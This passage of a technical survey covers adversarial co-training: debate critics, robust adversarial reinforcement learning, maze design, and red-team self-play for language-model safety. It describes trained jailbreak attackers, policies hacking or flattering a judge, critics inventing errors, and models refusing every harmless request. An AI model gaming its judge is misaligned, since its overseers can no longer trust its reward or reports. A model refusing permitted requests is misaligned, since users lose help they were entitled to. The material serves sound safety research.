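Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, studied the critic's contribution without updating any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model scored every combination. Gould and colleagues then simulated a more optimised policy by drawing $n$ solutions with replacement and keeping the one with the highest score. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), the probability of keeping the solution with rank $i$ is

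$$\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With $N=50$ and $n=10$, the chance of selecting one of the five best solutions is 65%, up from 10% with a single draw. The same formula with the ranking reversed favours critiques that lower the policy's score. This makes it possible to optimise one player without changing the other.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Optimising the critic as well did not measurably change accuracy. A rebuttal from the policy helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

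Gould and colleagues call the result on critic optimisation inconclusive. The main experiment used only 28 questions, and the estimates get noisier under stronger selection because fewer distinct critiques carry any weight. The critics also couldn't reason privately before writing. By the time they raised a real objection, they had often raised several false ones, giving the judge reason to distrust them.

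Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with no optimisation of either player. Their critic was free to agree with the solution. For comparison, they had the policy defend its solution to the judge without a critic. The table shows the effect of adding a critic on the judge's macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising correct and wrong solutions:

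| Task | Policy and critic | Judge | Share solved alone (policy, judge) | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
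| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |

The small changes for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair are consistent with chance. In the other three pairs, the critic led the judge to accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions (a higher $h$), while the judge's rate of rejecting correct ones ($f$) stayed about the same.

In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the other two pairs, critic and judge classified solutions about equally well, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. These two differences appeared together, so the experiment can't show which one matters. Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and described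 the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

### Why a fixed critic sometimes suffices

The experiments disagree most clearly about fixed critics, which helped in the tests by Gould and by Elasky and colleagues but not in Kenton and colleagues' training runs. One plausible reason is how much the task policy could adapt:

| Experiment | How the policy adapts | How the critic adapts | Result |
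|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Judge's verdicts stay informative for longer and peak accuracy is higher |
| Wells and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy rises but the judge gets worse |
| Gould and colleagues | Selection among 50 solutions | None, or selection among 50 critiques | A critic usually helps; optimising it has no measurable effect |
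| Elasky and colleagues | None | None | A critic helps in three of five pairs |

A policy that can only choose among its initial solutions has few chances to find arguments that a fixed critic can't answer. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common and teach the policy to use it on other problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the policy hacked the judge sooner. They suggest that the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, so the policy can learn to exploit them from a few examples, whereas mathematical skill transfers less easily. Gould and colleagues select solutions separately for each question, so their method can't capture how a trick learned on one question transfers to others.

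The critics' incentives also differed. Elasky and colleagues' critic earned nothing by persuading the judge, which may be why it rarely led the judge to reject correct solutions. Training with a reward of $1-r$ gives the critic an incentive to persuade, so the judge's ability to check claims matters more. The results agree better on this point. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge worked through the disputed steps and often recognized a bluff, while the weakened one, which couldn't reason first, often believed it. Gould and colleagues' judge had to give its verdict in a single token, so it couldn't check a critique step by step.

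All these comparisons come from tasks with checkable answers. A judge has less to check an argument against on questions of taste or value, and Kenton and colleagues expect it to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or confident assertion. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing such tasks with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training and stands in for the truth. Results with AI judges may also not carry over to people. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between the two.

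## How does a policy train against an adversary that chooses its inputs?

When an attacker chooses the forces, tasks or prompts that the task policy faces, either player can earn reward without the task policy improving. An attacker rewarded only when the task policy fails can learn to set impossible tasks, and a task policy rewarded only for avoiding harm can learn to refuse every request.

### Forces on a simulated robot

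Policies that learn to walk in a simulator often fail when the robot's mass or the floor's friction differs from the simulator's. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) treats such differences as extra forces. For example, unexpected friction acts like a push on the feet against the direction of motion. A policy that copes with the worst pushes should therefore cope with many changes in mass and friction, without developers having to list them all in advance.

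The attacker applies forces to chosen points on the robot, such as its feet, and receives the negative of the task policy's reward. The attacker and the task policy take turns training, as in the linear-quadratic version, with several steps of trust region policy optimisation per turn.

The attacker can learn specific tactics. With Hopper, a one-legged robot, it pushed horizontally against the robot's motion during jumps and pulled upwards while the foot was on the ground, which reduced its grip.

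Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per robot from different random starts, both with and without an attacker. These are the average rewards of the best policies when nothing disturbs the robot:

| Robot | Trained without an attacker | Trained with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
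| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best policy improved by 7 to 8% on two robots and hardly changed on the others. The average over all 50 starts rose on every robot except the pendulum, so part of the benefit was probably fewer bad runs. The policies also kept more of their reward when mass or friction changed, and when a new attacker trained against them while they stayed fixed. But the new attacker resembled the one from training, so this last test gives little evidence of how the policies would handle other kinds of disturbance.

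### When the attacker is too strong

Zhang, Hu and Başar showed that an attacker can destabilise even a linear system. Pinto and colleagues warn that, in more complex tasks, large forces make learning unstable and an unreasonably strong attacker can always prevent success. The task policy then gets the same low reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) saw this happen with Hopper in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their attacker could twist every joint, and its maximum strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 iterations. Once the attacker reached full strength, the task policy's reward fell to zero and stayed there. A gradual increase therefore helps only if the task is still possible at the attacker's final strength.

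Another kind of schedule keeps the maximum force the same but makes the attacker choose badly at first. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, call their version QARL. The attacker picks a push $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\nu(a\mid s)\propto \exp\!\big(-Q(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return the task policy can expect after that push, apart from an entropy term, and $\alpha$ is a temperature. Suppose one push lowers the return by 10 more than another. At $\alpha=100$, the attacker chooses the more harmful push only 1.1 times as often as the other. At $\alpha=10$ the ratio is 2.7, and at $\alpha=1$ it is about 22,000. Training starts with a high temperature, so the pushes are almost random, and lowers it as the task policy improves. In the limit of zero temperature, the game is the original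 one again.

Reddi and colleagues report better performance and robustness than with the 2017 method on several simulated robots. The schedule still needs a sensible maximum force. *UACER* (2025), a later method tested with QARL's robot settings, caps the attacker's force separately for each task to keep the policy from collapsing.

The effect of a push also depends on what the robot is doing. A running robot may absorb a push that would topple one already stumbling, and once it has fallen, the rest of the run contains little useful information. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, therefore reduce the attacker's reward in dangerous states. Their method, RACER, gives it

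$$r_a=-\big(r_p+R(s)\big),\qquad R(s)=\sum_i \beta_i\max(0,\;\epsilon_i-s_i),$$

where $r_p$ is the task policy's reward. Each $s_i$ is a physical quantity, such as the height of the torso, that becomes dangerous below a threshold $\epsilon_i$. For quantities that become dangerous above a threshold, the difference is reversed.

Suppose the policy gets a reward of 0.9 per step while running freely, 0.5 while pushes slow it down and 0.1 after a fall. An ordinary attacker gets the negative of each reward, so it does best by knocking the robot over. If the risk term $R(s)$ is 1 after a fall, the attacker's reward for a fall drops from −0.1 to −1.1, and it does best by slowing the robot without toppling it. If the risk term is below 0.4, the attacker still does best by causing a fall.

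Wu and colleagues compared three attackers on a walking robot over five random seeds. The policy earned higher and more consistent returns when the attacker weakened its attacks in dangerous states than when the attacker ignored the danger. Strengthening attacks in those states badly destabilised training. Weakening them may give the policy less practice at recovering from near-falls, and it requires developers to know which physical quantities signal danger.

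RACER also changes the value functions (the "critic" in the title means a value function). The underlying algorithm trains two of them and learns from the lower estimate, because value functions tend to overestimate. Under attack, the two estimates differ more, and the lower one becomes too low. For example, if they are 10 and 6 for an action worth 8, the policy learns from the 6. RACER adds a penalty on the squared difference, scaled to the size of the estimates, which brings them closer without making them identical.

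### Mazes without an exit

A limit on force doesn't help when the attacker designs the whole task. Dennis and colleagues had an attacker build mazes on a grid by placing the task policy's starting point, then the goal, then obstacles one at a time. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the task policy's reward, the easiest way for it to score well is to wall off the goal.

Their solution, PAIRED, adds another policy, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze. The attacker's reward is the difference between the two policies' returns,

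$$\text{regret}=U(\pi_A)-U(\pi),$$

where $\pi_A$ is the antagonist and $\pi$ the task policy. Strictly, regret compares a policy with the best possible one, so the antagonist serves as an estimate of what is achievable.

Suppose a solved maze is worth 1 minus 0.01 for every step taken, and an unsolved one is worth 0:

| Maze | Task policy's return | Antagonist's return | Attacker's reward for failure | Attacker's reward from regret |
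|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both solve it in 10 steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, in 20 steps | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, in 60 steps | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

An attacker rewarded for failure gets its maximum reward, 0, from every maze that the task policy fails. As the policy improves, only mazes without a path are certain to keep giving that maximum. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that regret on an unsolvable maze is 0, so an attacker rewarded for regret gains nothing by building one. Its best choice in the table is the 20-step maze, the easiest one that the task policy can't solve. Once the policy learns to solve that maze, the attacker has to build a harder one.

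Accounts of PAIRED differ slightly on how the two policies train. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes the antagonist as maximising regret and the task policy as minimising it, while *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* describes both as maximising their own returns. Both objectives give the policies the same gradient on average, because neither policy can affect the other's return in a given maze, so subtracting that return acts as a baseline in an ordinary policy gradient.

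To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues let both policies try each maze several times and subtract the task policy's average return from the antagonist's best. This estimated gap can be positive even when the two policies are equally good. If each solves a maze half the time for a return of 0.8, the antagonist's best of four attempts averages 0.75 and the task policy averages 0.4. The attacker therefore receives an average reward of 0.35 for a maze that both policies solve only sometimes, but still receives zero for an impossible one.

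If training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the attacker and antagonist jointly play a best response, the task policy minimises its worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues also prove that such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do so and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than both the spread of returns among successes and the spread among failures. The returns in the table violate this condition, because successes range from 0.4 to 0.9, a spread of 0.5, while the worst success is only 0.4 above a failure. Neither result guarantees that training reaches the equilibrium. A maze that is solvable but too hard for the antagonist has an estimated regret of 0, the same as an impossible maze, so the attacker's objective doesn't distinguish between them.

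In the experiments, mazes became steadily more complex under PAIRED. Dennis and colleagues then tested the policies on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts at each:

| Training mazes | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Built by an attacker paid for failure | 10% | 0% |
| Built by an attacker paid by regret | 40% | 18% |

Regret also kept the Hopper task possible without a hand-set limit on the attacker's strength.

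An attacker rewarded for the task policy's failures can also teach that policy bad behavior. In a grid world from *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), the task policy loses 1 point for every step before it reaches a hidden goal and 15 for entering lava, even if the goal is there. Each attempt lasts at most 20 steps. If the attacker always puts the goal in a lava cell three steps away, the policy loses 17 points by walking into the lava and 20 by avoiding it, so it learns to walk into lava. The attacker has much less incentive to do this if it is rewarded for regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the policy's score. For a task policy that never finds the goal, the regret is 3 when the goal is in lava and 18 when it is in a safe cell at the same distance.

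### Refusing everything

In safety training for language models, the attacker writes prompts intended to get harmful answers from the task policy. The policy can handle nearly all of these prompts by refusing, but it may learn to refuse harmless requests as well.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both the attacker and the task policy, using a method called Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious, and the task policy responds to the rewritten prompt. Both can reason privately before they write. A separate judge model then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal.

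The task policy gains or loses points for two things, avoiding harmful content and refusing exactly when it should. The attacker's score on both is the opposite. It also earns points for keeping the seed's category, so it can't turn a harmless request into a harmful one. If each part is worth one point, the task policy's rewards are:

| Rewritten prompt | Refusal | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | −2 |
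| Harmless | 0 | 2 |

If every prompt were harmful, a policy could get the maximum reward by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues use equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, so refusing everything gets an average reward of 1, compared with 2 for refusing only the harmful prompts. If a prompt is harmful with probability $q$, refusing gets $2q$ on average and answering gets $2-4q$. Refusing therefore has the higher average reward whenever $q$ is above one third, even if the prompt is probably harmless.

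Blanket refusal occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues applied LLM-LAT, a method based on perturbation search, to Llama-3.1-8B. It removed nearly all harmful answers, but the model also answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests on XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous, down from 92.4%.

Liu and colleagues prove that, at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified zero-sum game, the task policy responds safely to every prompt. A refusal always scores 0, so a policy that scored below 0 on some prompt could do better by refusing it. The guarantee covers safety only as the reward model measures it, and a policy that refuses everything also satisfies it. The harmless seeds remove the incentive to refuse everything.

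### What a moving attacker adds

Training against an attacker that keeps learning gave better protection than training against fixed attacks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's chat answers with GPT-4o's:

| Training | Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 36.9% |
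| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary chat examples | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary chat examples | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 37.7% |

Self-play alone was the safest but made the model's ordinary answers much worse. Mixing in chat examples restored their quality but made the model somewhat less safe. With this model, the version without private reasoning had a chat score similar to the final method's, and fewer attacks on it succeeded. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, that version answered only 52.8% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 93.6% for the final method.

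Self-RedTeam gave less protection against attackers that plan over several turns. One such automated attacker succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B in 76% of cases before training and 66% after. Each training game has one exchange, so the policy never trains on longer conversations.

### Separate models with different aims

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one network as both the attacker and the task policy. A model that writes harmful attacks when given the right prompt is unsafe to deploy. The two roles can also interfere with each other, for example if the attacker becomes more reluctant to write attacks as the task policy learns to refuse. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models.

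AdvGame also drops the zero-sum reward. With that reward, the attacker could win by making the task policy write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the policy complies with a harmful request or gives a safe deflection to a harmless one. Gibberish earns little reward in either case, so the attacker has to get the policy to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful.

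For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the task policy answers each one twice. A judge model compares the two answers to each prompt, and DPO trains the task policy on the judge's preferences. The judge then compares the better answer to one prompt with the better answer to the other by the attacker's standard, and the resulting preference between the prompts is used to train the attacker. Prompts that change the seed's meaning always lose to ones that preserve it. The attacker and task policy generate this data using running averages of their recent weights, so the data changes more slowly during training.

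Paulus and colleagues argue that this game has a unique equilibrium when both policies are tabular. They reason that the best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the task policy has the same single optimum against every attacker. This treats the task policy as knowing whether the seed was harmful, but in training it sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt can come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the best response depends on how often the attacker uses it for each.

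They tested what each part of AdvGame contributes on Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench and DAN are two more collections of attacks, and the figures are the shares that succeed:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer on its own | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
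| Latest weights instead of running averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

Training the attacker helped, but less than comparing answers in pairs or averaging the weights. The quality of the reward and the stability of the training data can therefore matter more than a learned adversary.

With GRPO, rewards fluctuated strongly and the task policy's performance eventually declined. GRPO may not be the cause, because this version also used a judge that scores one answer at a time. With that kind of judge, DPO did worse than GRPO on WildJailbreak and about as well on HarmBench. Paulus and colleagues say that better settings or rewards might make GRPO work.

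### Making GRPO work

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a method that first trains the attacker alone against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The attacker and the task policy then take turns training for ten steps each. If both models start untrained, the task policy wins too easily, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. When every attack fails, the scores are all about the same, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

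Removing a model's safety training isn't enough to make it a good attacker. A version of Llama-3.1-8B without refusals succeeded against GPT-4.1 on only 14% of HarmBench requests in a single turn, while a Qwen2.5-7B attacker trained with AdvGRPO succeeded on 69.5%.

The attacker has several rewards, including one for how fully the task policy's response meets the harmful request and one for how well the prompt follows its instructions. Simply adding them lets the reward with the larger spread dominate. Suppose the attacker writes four prompts, and only one has any success:

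| Prompt | Success score | Prompt score | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.21 | −1.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.77 | 0.73 |

If the scores are added before GRPO normalises them, training discourages the only prompt that worked. AdvGRPO normalises each score within the group first and then adds the results, so this prompt gets the highest advantage. (A final rescaling across the whole batch follows.)

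To keep the task policy from refusing everything, each of its training batches also includes harmless requests, with a reward for answering them helpfully. The attacker doesn't rewrite these requests, whereas in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame it does. The task policy could therefore partly learn to recognise the attacker's style instead of judging the content of a request.

All three methods have results for Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the figure before and after training, as the method's own developers measured it. AdvGRPO's figures are for a 14-billion-parameter attacker:

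| Benchmark | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attacks that succeed | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 4.7% | 18.8% → 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, attacks that succeed | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
| DAN, attacks that succeed | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% → 97.9% | 100% → 94.4% | 99.2% → 88.8% |
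| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 94.8% → 96.0% | 82.4% → 81.2% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

The groups used different judges and settings, so their starting values differ even for the same model, and only large differences between methods are meaningful. Bullwinkel and colleagues report higher XSTest compliance for their method than for AdvGame, but they copied AdvGame's figure from its paper, where the untrained model also scored 13 points lower than in their own test. Neither method changed XSTest compliance by more than two points.

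AdvGame and AdvGRPO hardly changed the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the score stayed at 71.8% with AdvGame and went from 73.5% to 73.3% with AdvGRPO. The main drawback appears to be unnecessary refusals. With AdvGRPO, replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with the 14-billion-parameter one cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the share of harmless requests answered on the same benchmark also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%. The drop was larger when AdvGame trained Llama-3.1-8B, which went from answering 98.8% of these requests to 69.9%.

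Bullwinkel and colleagues removed parts of AdvGRPO one at a time and trained each version with three random seeds. The average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 21.8% to 32.1% without the attacker's separate training, and to 30.4% without separate normalisation. Both averages are uncertain, because the standard deviations across seeds were 17 and 15 points. Surprisingly, every version trained stably, so although these two measures may improve safety, they don't explain why GRPO was unstable in AdvGame. Several other differences could explain it, including the stronger judge, GPT-4.1.

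### Attacks that become alike

Policy gradients tend to reduce the number of strategies an attacker uses. If one strategy works 60% of the time and another 50%, training shifts probability towards the first until the attacker rarely tries the second. This shift can reverse if the task policy learns to resist the first strategy, but only if the attacker still tries the second often enough for its now higher success rate to affect the updates.

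Liu and colleagues found that co-training through self-play helped keep attacks varied. When they trained only the attacker, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of strategies was 4.6, up from 1.9. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks.

AdvGRPO's attacks still collapsed onto a few ways of framing a request, which may be why its task policy improved less on DAN than on the other attack benchmarks. The contrast with Self-RedTeam may come from differences in the learning algorithm or the training data. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrote a mixture of 26,000 harmful and harmless seeds, while AdvGRPO's attacker trained only on harmful requests from a more focused dataset.

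Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the attacker's choice of tokens more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other stabilised the randomness of the tokens but left the dominant strategy unchanged, because an attacker can express the same strategy in many words. They suggest rewarding the attacker for strategies that differ from its recent ones, varying its instructions, or adding attacks from outside sources to the task policy's training, but they haven't tested any of these.

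## How can degenerating co-training be detected and repaired?

Developers can read an attacker's prompts to see whether it repeats one tactic. Other failures of co-training are harder to spot, because individual outputs look normal and the average reward stays the same. Developers need separate tests to detect these failures, since no single test covers them all.

### Five ways to fail

Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs met similar problems long before language models. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) uses Watson and Pollack's 2001 classification of these problems. Cycling is more likely when strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Overspecialisation, in which a population becomes good at only part of the task, is more likely when there are several objectives. Disengagement, in which one population wins so reliably that neither gets useful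 feedback, is more likely when the rules favour one side.

For learned adversaries, it helps to distinguish five failures. The table shows how each might look if a task policy writes biographies of Marie Curie and a critic looks for errors:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Cycling | The policy moves its one error from dates to places to names as the critic changes what it checks |
| One side dominating | The critic finds an error in every biography, so all biographies get the same reward |
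| Mode collapse | The critic disputes the year of a Nobel Prize every time |
| Useless equilibrium | The policy makes no checkable claims, so the critic has nothing to dispute |
| Both sides exploiting the source of reward | The policy flatters the judge, the critic invents errors, and the judge decides by tone |

A useless equilibrium still counts as a solution in game theory, because neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. More training or a better optimiser won't fix it, because the problem is in the rules of the game.

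### What a flat reward curve can hide

A task policy that wins 50% of its games throughout training may be improving at the same rate as its opponent, which is what developers want. The win rate would look the same if the players were cycling, if neither were learning, or if both were getting better at misleading the judge. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes the Red Queen effect, in which populations keep adapting to each other but make only temporary gains.

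A rising curve is also ambiguous, because the policy can win more often when its opponent gets worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the task policy checkpoint at which the attacker's reward levelled off. They reasoned that neither model improves after that point and that further training could fit the policy to a narrow range of attacks. A plateau alone doesn't show that the models have stopped improving, since the attacker's reward would also level off if both kept improving at the same pace.

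### When one side wins almost every time

A GRPO group teaches the model nothing if all its rewards are equal. With eight samples, a reward of 0 or 1 and a win rate of $p$, the probability that a group contains both wins and losses is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

The share of groups with a signal is 99% at a win rate of $p=0.5$, 57% at $p=0.1$ and 7.7% at $p=0.01$. At a win rate of 1%, about 12 of every 13 groups provide no signal. The formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$, so the winning player also has little to learn from, and both can stall. Groups of 64 samples would raise the share with a signal from 7.7% to 47%, but they need eight times the computation and contain no more wins per sample.

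The average win rate can hide this problem. If the policy wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 1% on the other half, its average is 50%, but only 7.7% of groups have unequal rewards and so provide a training signal. Developers can detect this by recording the share of groups with unequal rewards.

Graded rewards make exact ties rarer but can amplify noise. Suppose a judge gives eight verdicts on each of eight equally bad answers and, by chance, accepts one answer once. That answer's reward is 0.125 and the others get 0. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the judge had accepted it all eight times. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.11 if accepted once and 0.875 if accepted all eight times. Cai and colleagues left the division out of RARO because they found it introduced bias.

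When one player dominates, developers usually slow it down, for example with gated updates or a curriculum that limits an attacker's strength, but they first need to know why it is winning. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) train an attacker that spreads a harmful request over several harmless-looking turns. Their judge distinguishes genuine attacks that the task policy refuses from attempts that pose no real threat. The two players' rewards add up to −0.3 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the game isn't zero-sum, but attempts that pose no real threat no longer count as successful defence.

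### Training a fresh opponent

Developers can look for hidden weaknesses by freezing the task policy and training a new adversary against it. If the new adversary earns $u$ on average and the value of the game is $v$, the policy's exploitability is at least $u-v$. It could be higher because training may not find the best response.

Nobody knows $v$ for a realistic language task, but it is the same for every version of the policy, so $u$ is enough for a comparison. For example, if new critics win 70% of games against a version from the middle of training and 55% against the final one, the final one is probably harder to exploit. The comparison is only fair if the critics had the same amount of training. Kirchner and colleagues similarly tested their verifiers by measuring how long new adversaries took to succeed.

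A new adversary can also fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's strength. If it starts with a win rate of 1%, fewer than 8% of its GRPO groups provide a training signal, and it may never find an existing weakness. Training several adversaries from different starting points, including saved versions from earlier in the run, reduces this risk but requires more compute.

A policy can have zero exploitability and still be useless, as when the game only penalises harmful answers and the policy refuses every request. The judge's errors can also distort measured exploitability, because a critic earns the same reward for misleading the judge as for finding a real mistake.

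### Playing old and new versions against each other

Games between saved versions need no further training. La Malfa and colleagues play four combinations of trained and untrained models, because a change in the attack success rate doesn't show which player changed. Suppose the success rates are:

| | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 40% | 10% |
| Trained attacker | 70% | 40% |

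The success rate between current opponents is 40% before and after training, yet both players have clearly improved. If all four success rates were 40%, the same flat curve would mean that training had achieved nothing.

Developers need versions of both players from throughout the run, because two versions of each can't reveal a cycle. A policy that beats the latest adversary but loses to older ones has probably forgotten how to handle them. With 20 versions per player and 100 games per pairing, playing every policy version against every adversary version takes 40,000 games. Kenton and colleagues played only nearby versions against each other, which takes fewer games. Even the full comparison can miss fast cycles, as well as weaknesses that no adversary in the run found.

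Testing a policy against opponents from outside the run covers some of that gap. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained language models to play a game between a hider and a seeker. The models improved against a familiar opponent, but their results against other opponents depended on which role they played, and some were weak or got worse. A policy's record against its training partners can therefore overstate how well it plays in general.

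### Comparing with the truth

Held-out ground truth is evidence that affects neither player's reward, such as known answers reserved for measurement. It is the most reliable way to detect that both players are exploiting a judge, because their rewards can stay normal while accuracy falls. It can also reveal useless equilibria if the test measures everything the policy is supposed to do. A safety test with only harmful requests would miss a policy that refuses everything, because it would give that policy a perfect score.

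A second judge can partly substitute for known answers when none exist. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Self-RedTeam, one with WildGuard as the judge and one with Qwen3Guard. In an evaluation that used WildGuard, the version trained with Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 safety measures. If most of the gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's errors, the version trained with WildGuard should have done better. Two judges can still share a weakness, especially if their training data is similar.

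Ground truth covers only the tasks that developers chose to label. A ground-truth test also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to choose settings or decide when to stop training, because they then select versions that happen to do well on that test.

### Counting strategies

Diversity measures can show mode collapse before performance falls. Liu and colleagues measured how many word sequences different outputs share (Self-BLEU) and how similar the outputs' sentence embeddings are, which are numerical representations of meaning. They also sorted attacks by tactic.

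One common way to count tactics is the exponential of their entropy,

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of outputs that use tactic $i$. Four equally common tactics give a value of 4. If one tactic accounts for 97% of outputs and the other three for 1% each, the value is 1.2, although the attacker still uses all four.

Measures of wording diversity can't detect an attacker that repeats one strategy in different words, so developers also need to classify strategies. More diversity isn't always better, since random text is diverse but useless, and a question given to a task policy may have only one correct answer.

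### Changing the rules of the game

The way to repair a useless equilibrium is to change the players' rewards. La Malfa and colleagues prove that, when a refusal is always safe, refusing every request is an optimal strategy in a game that rewards only safety. They propose an objective that selects, from the policies that never produce harm, the one that is most helpful in the worst case. Developers more often add harmless requests and reward useful answers.

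The same problem can arise with a discriminator. In *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a task policy to write texts with labelled claims and premises as extra training data for other models. In preliminary runs, the policy sometimes copied phrases from the real example in its prompt or changed them only slightly. Copies are hard to distinguish from real data but add nothing new, so the researchers penalized texts that resembled the example too closely.

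An attacker that sets tests needs a rule to exclude impossible ones. In *Generative Adversarial Loops*, Oj, Jain and colleagues (2026) search for inputs on which a faster approximation of a language model fails. They accept an input only if the original model handles it well and the approximation does worse by at least a set margin. This performance gap resembles regret in PAIRED, with the original model as the antagonist.

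Extra rewards can themselves create a bad equilibrium. La Malfa and colleagues give an example in which the policy can answer or refuse and gets 0 either way, so every strategy is an equilibrium. If developers add 1 point for answering, always answering becomes the only one. A safer design scores the state of the conversation after each turn $t$ as $\Phi_t$ and gives the change in score as a reward. Over $N$ turns, these rewards add up to

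$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})=\Phi_N-\Phi_0.$$

If $\Phi_0$ and $\Phi_N$ are fixed in advance, the players can't change the total, and the equilibria stay the same. La Malfa and colleagues' training gives more frequent feedback but lacks this guarantee, because it keeps the judge's final score as $\Phi_N$.

### Populations of opponents

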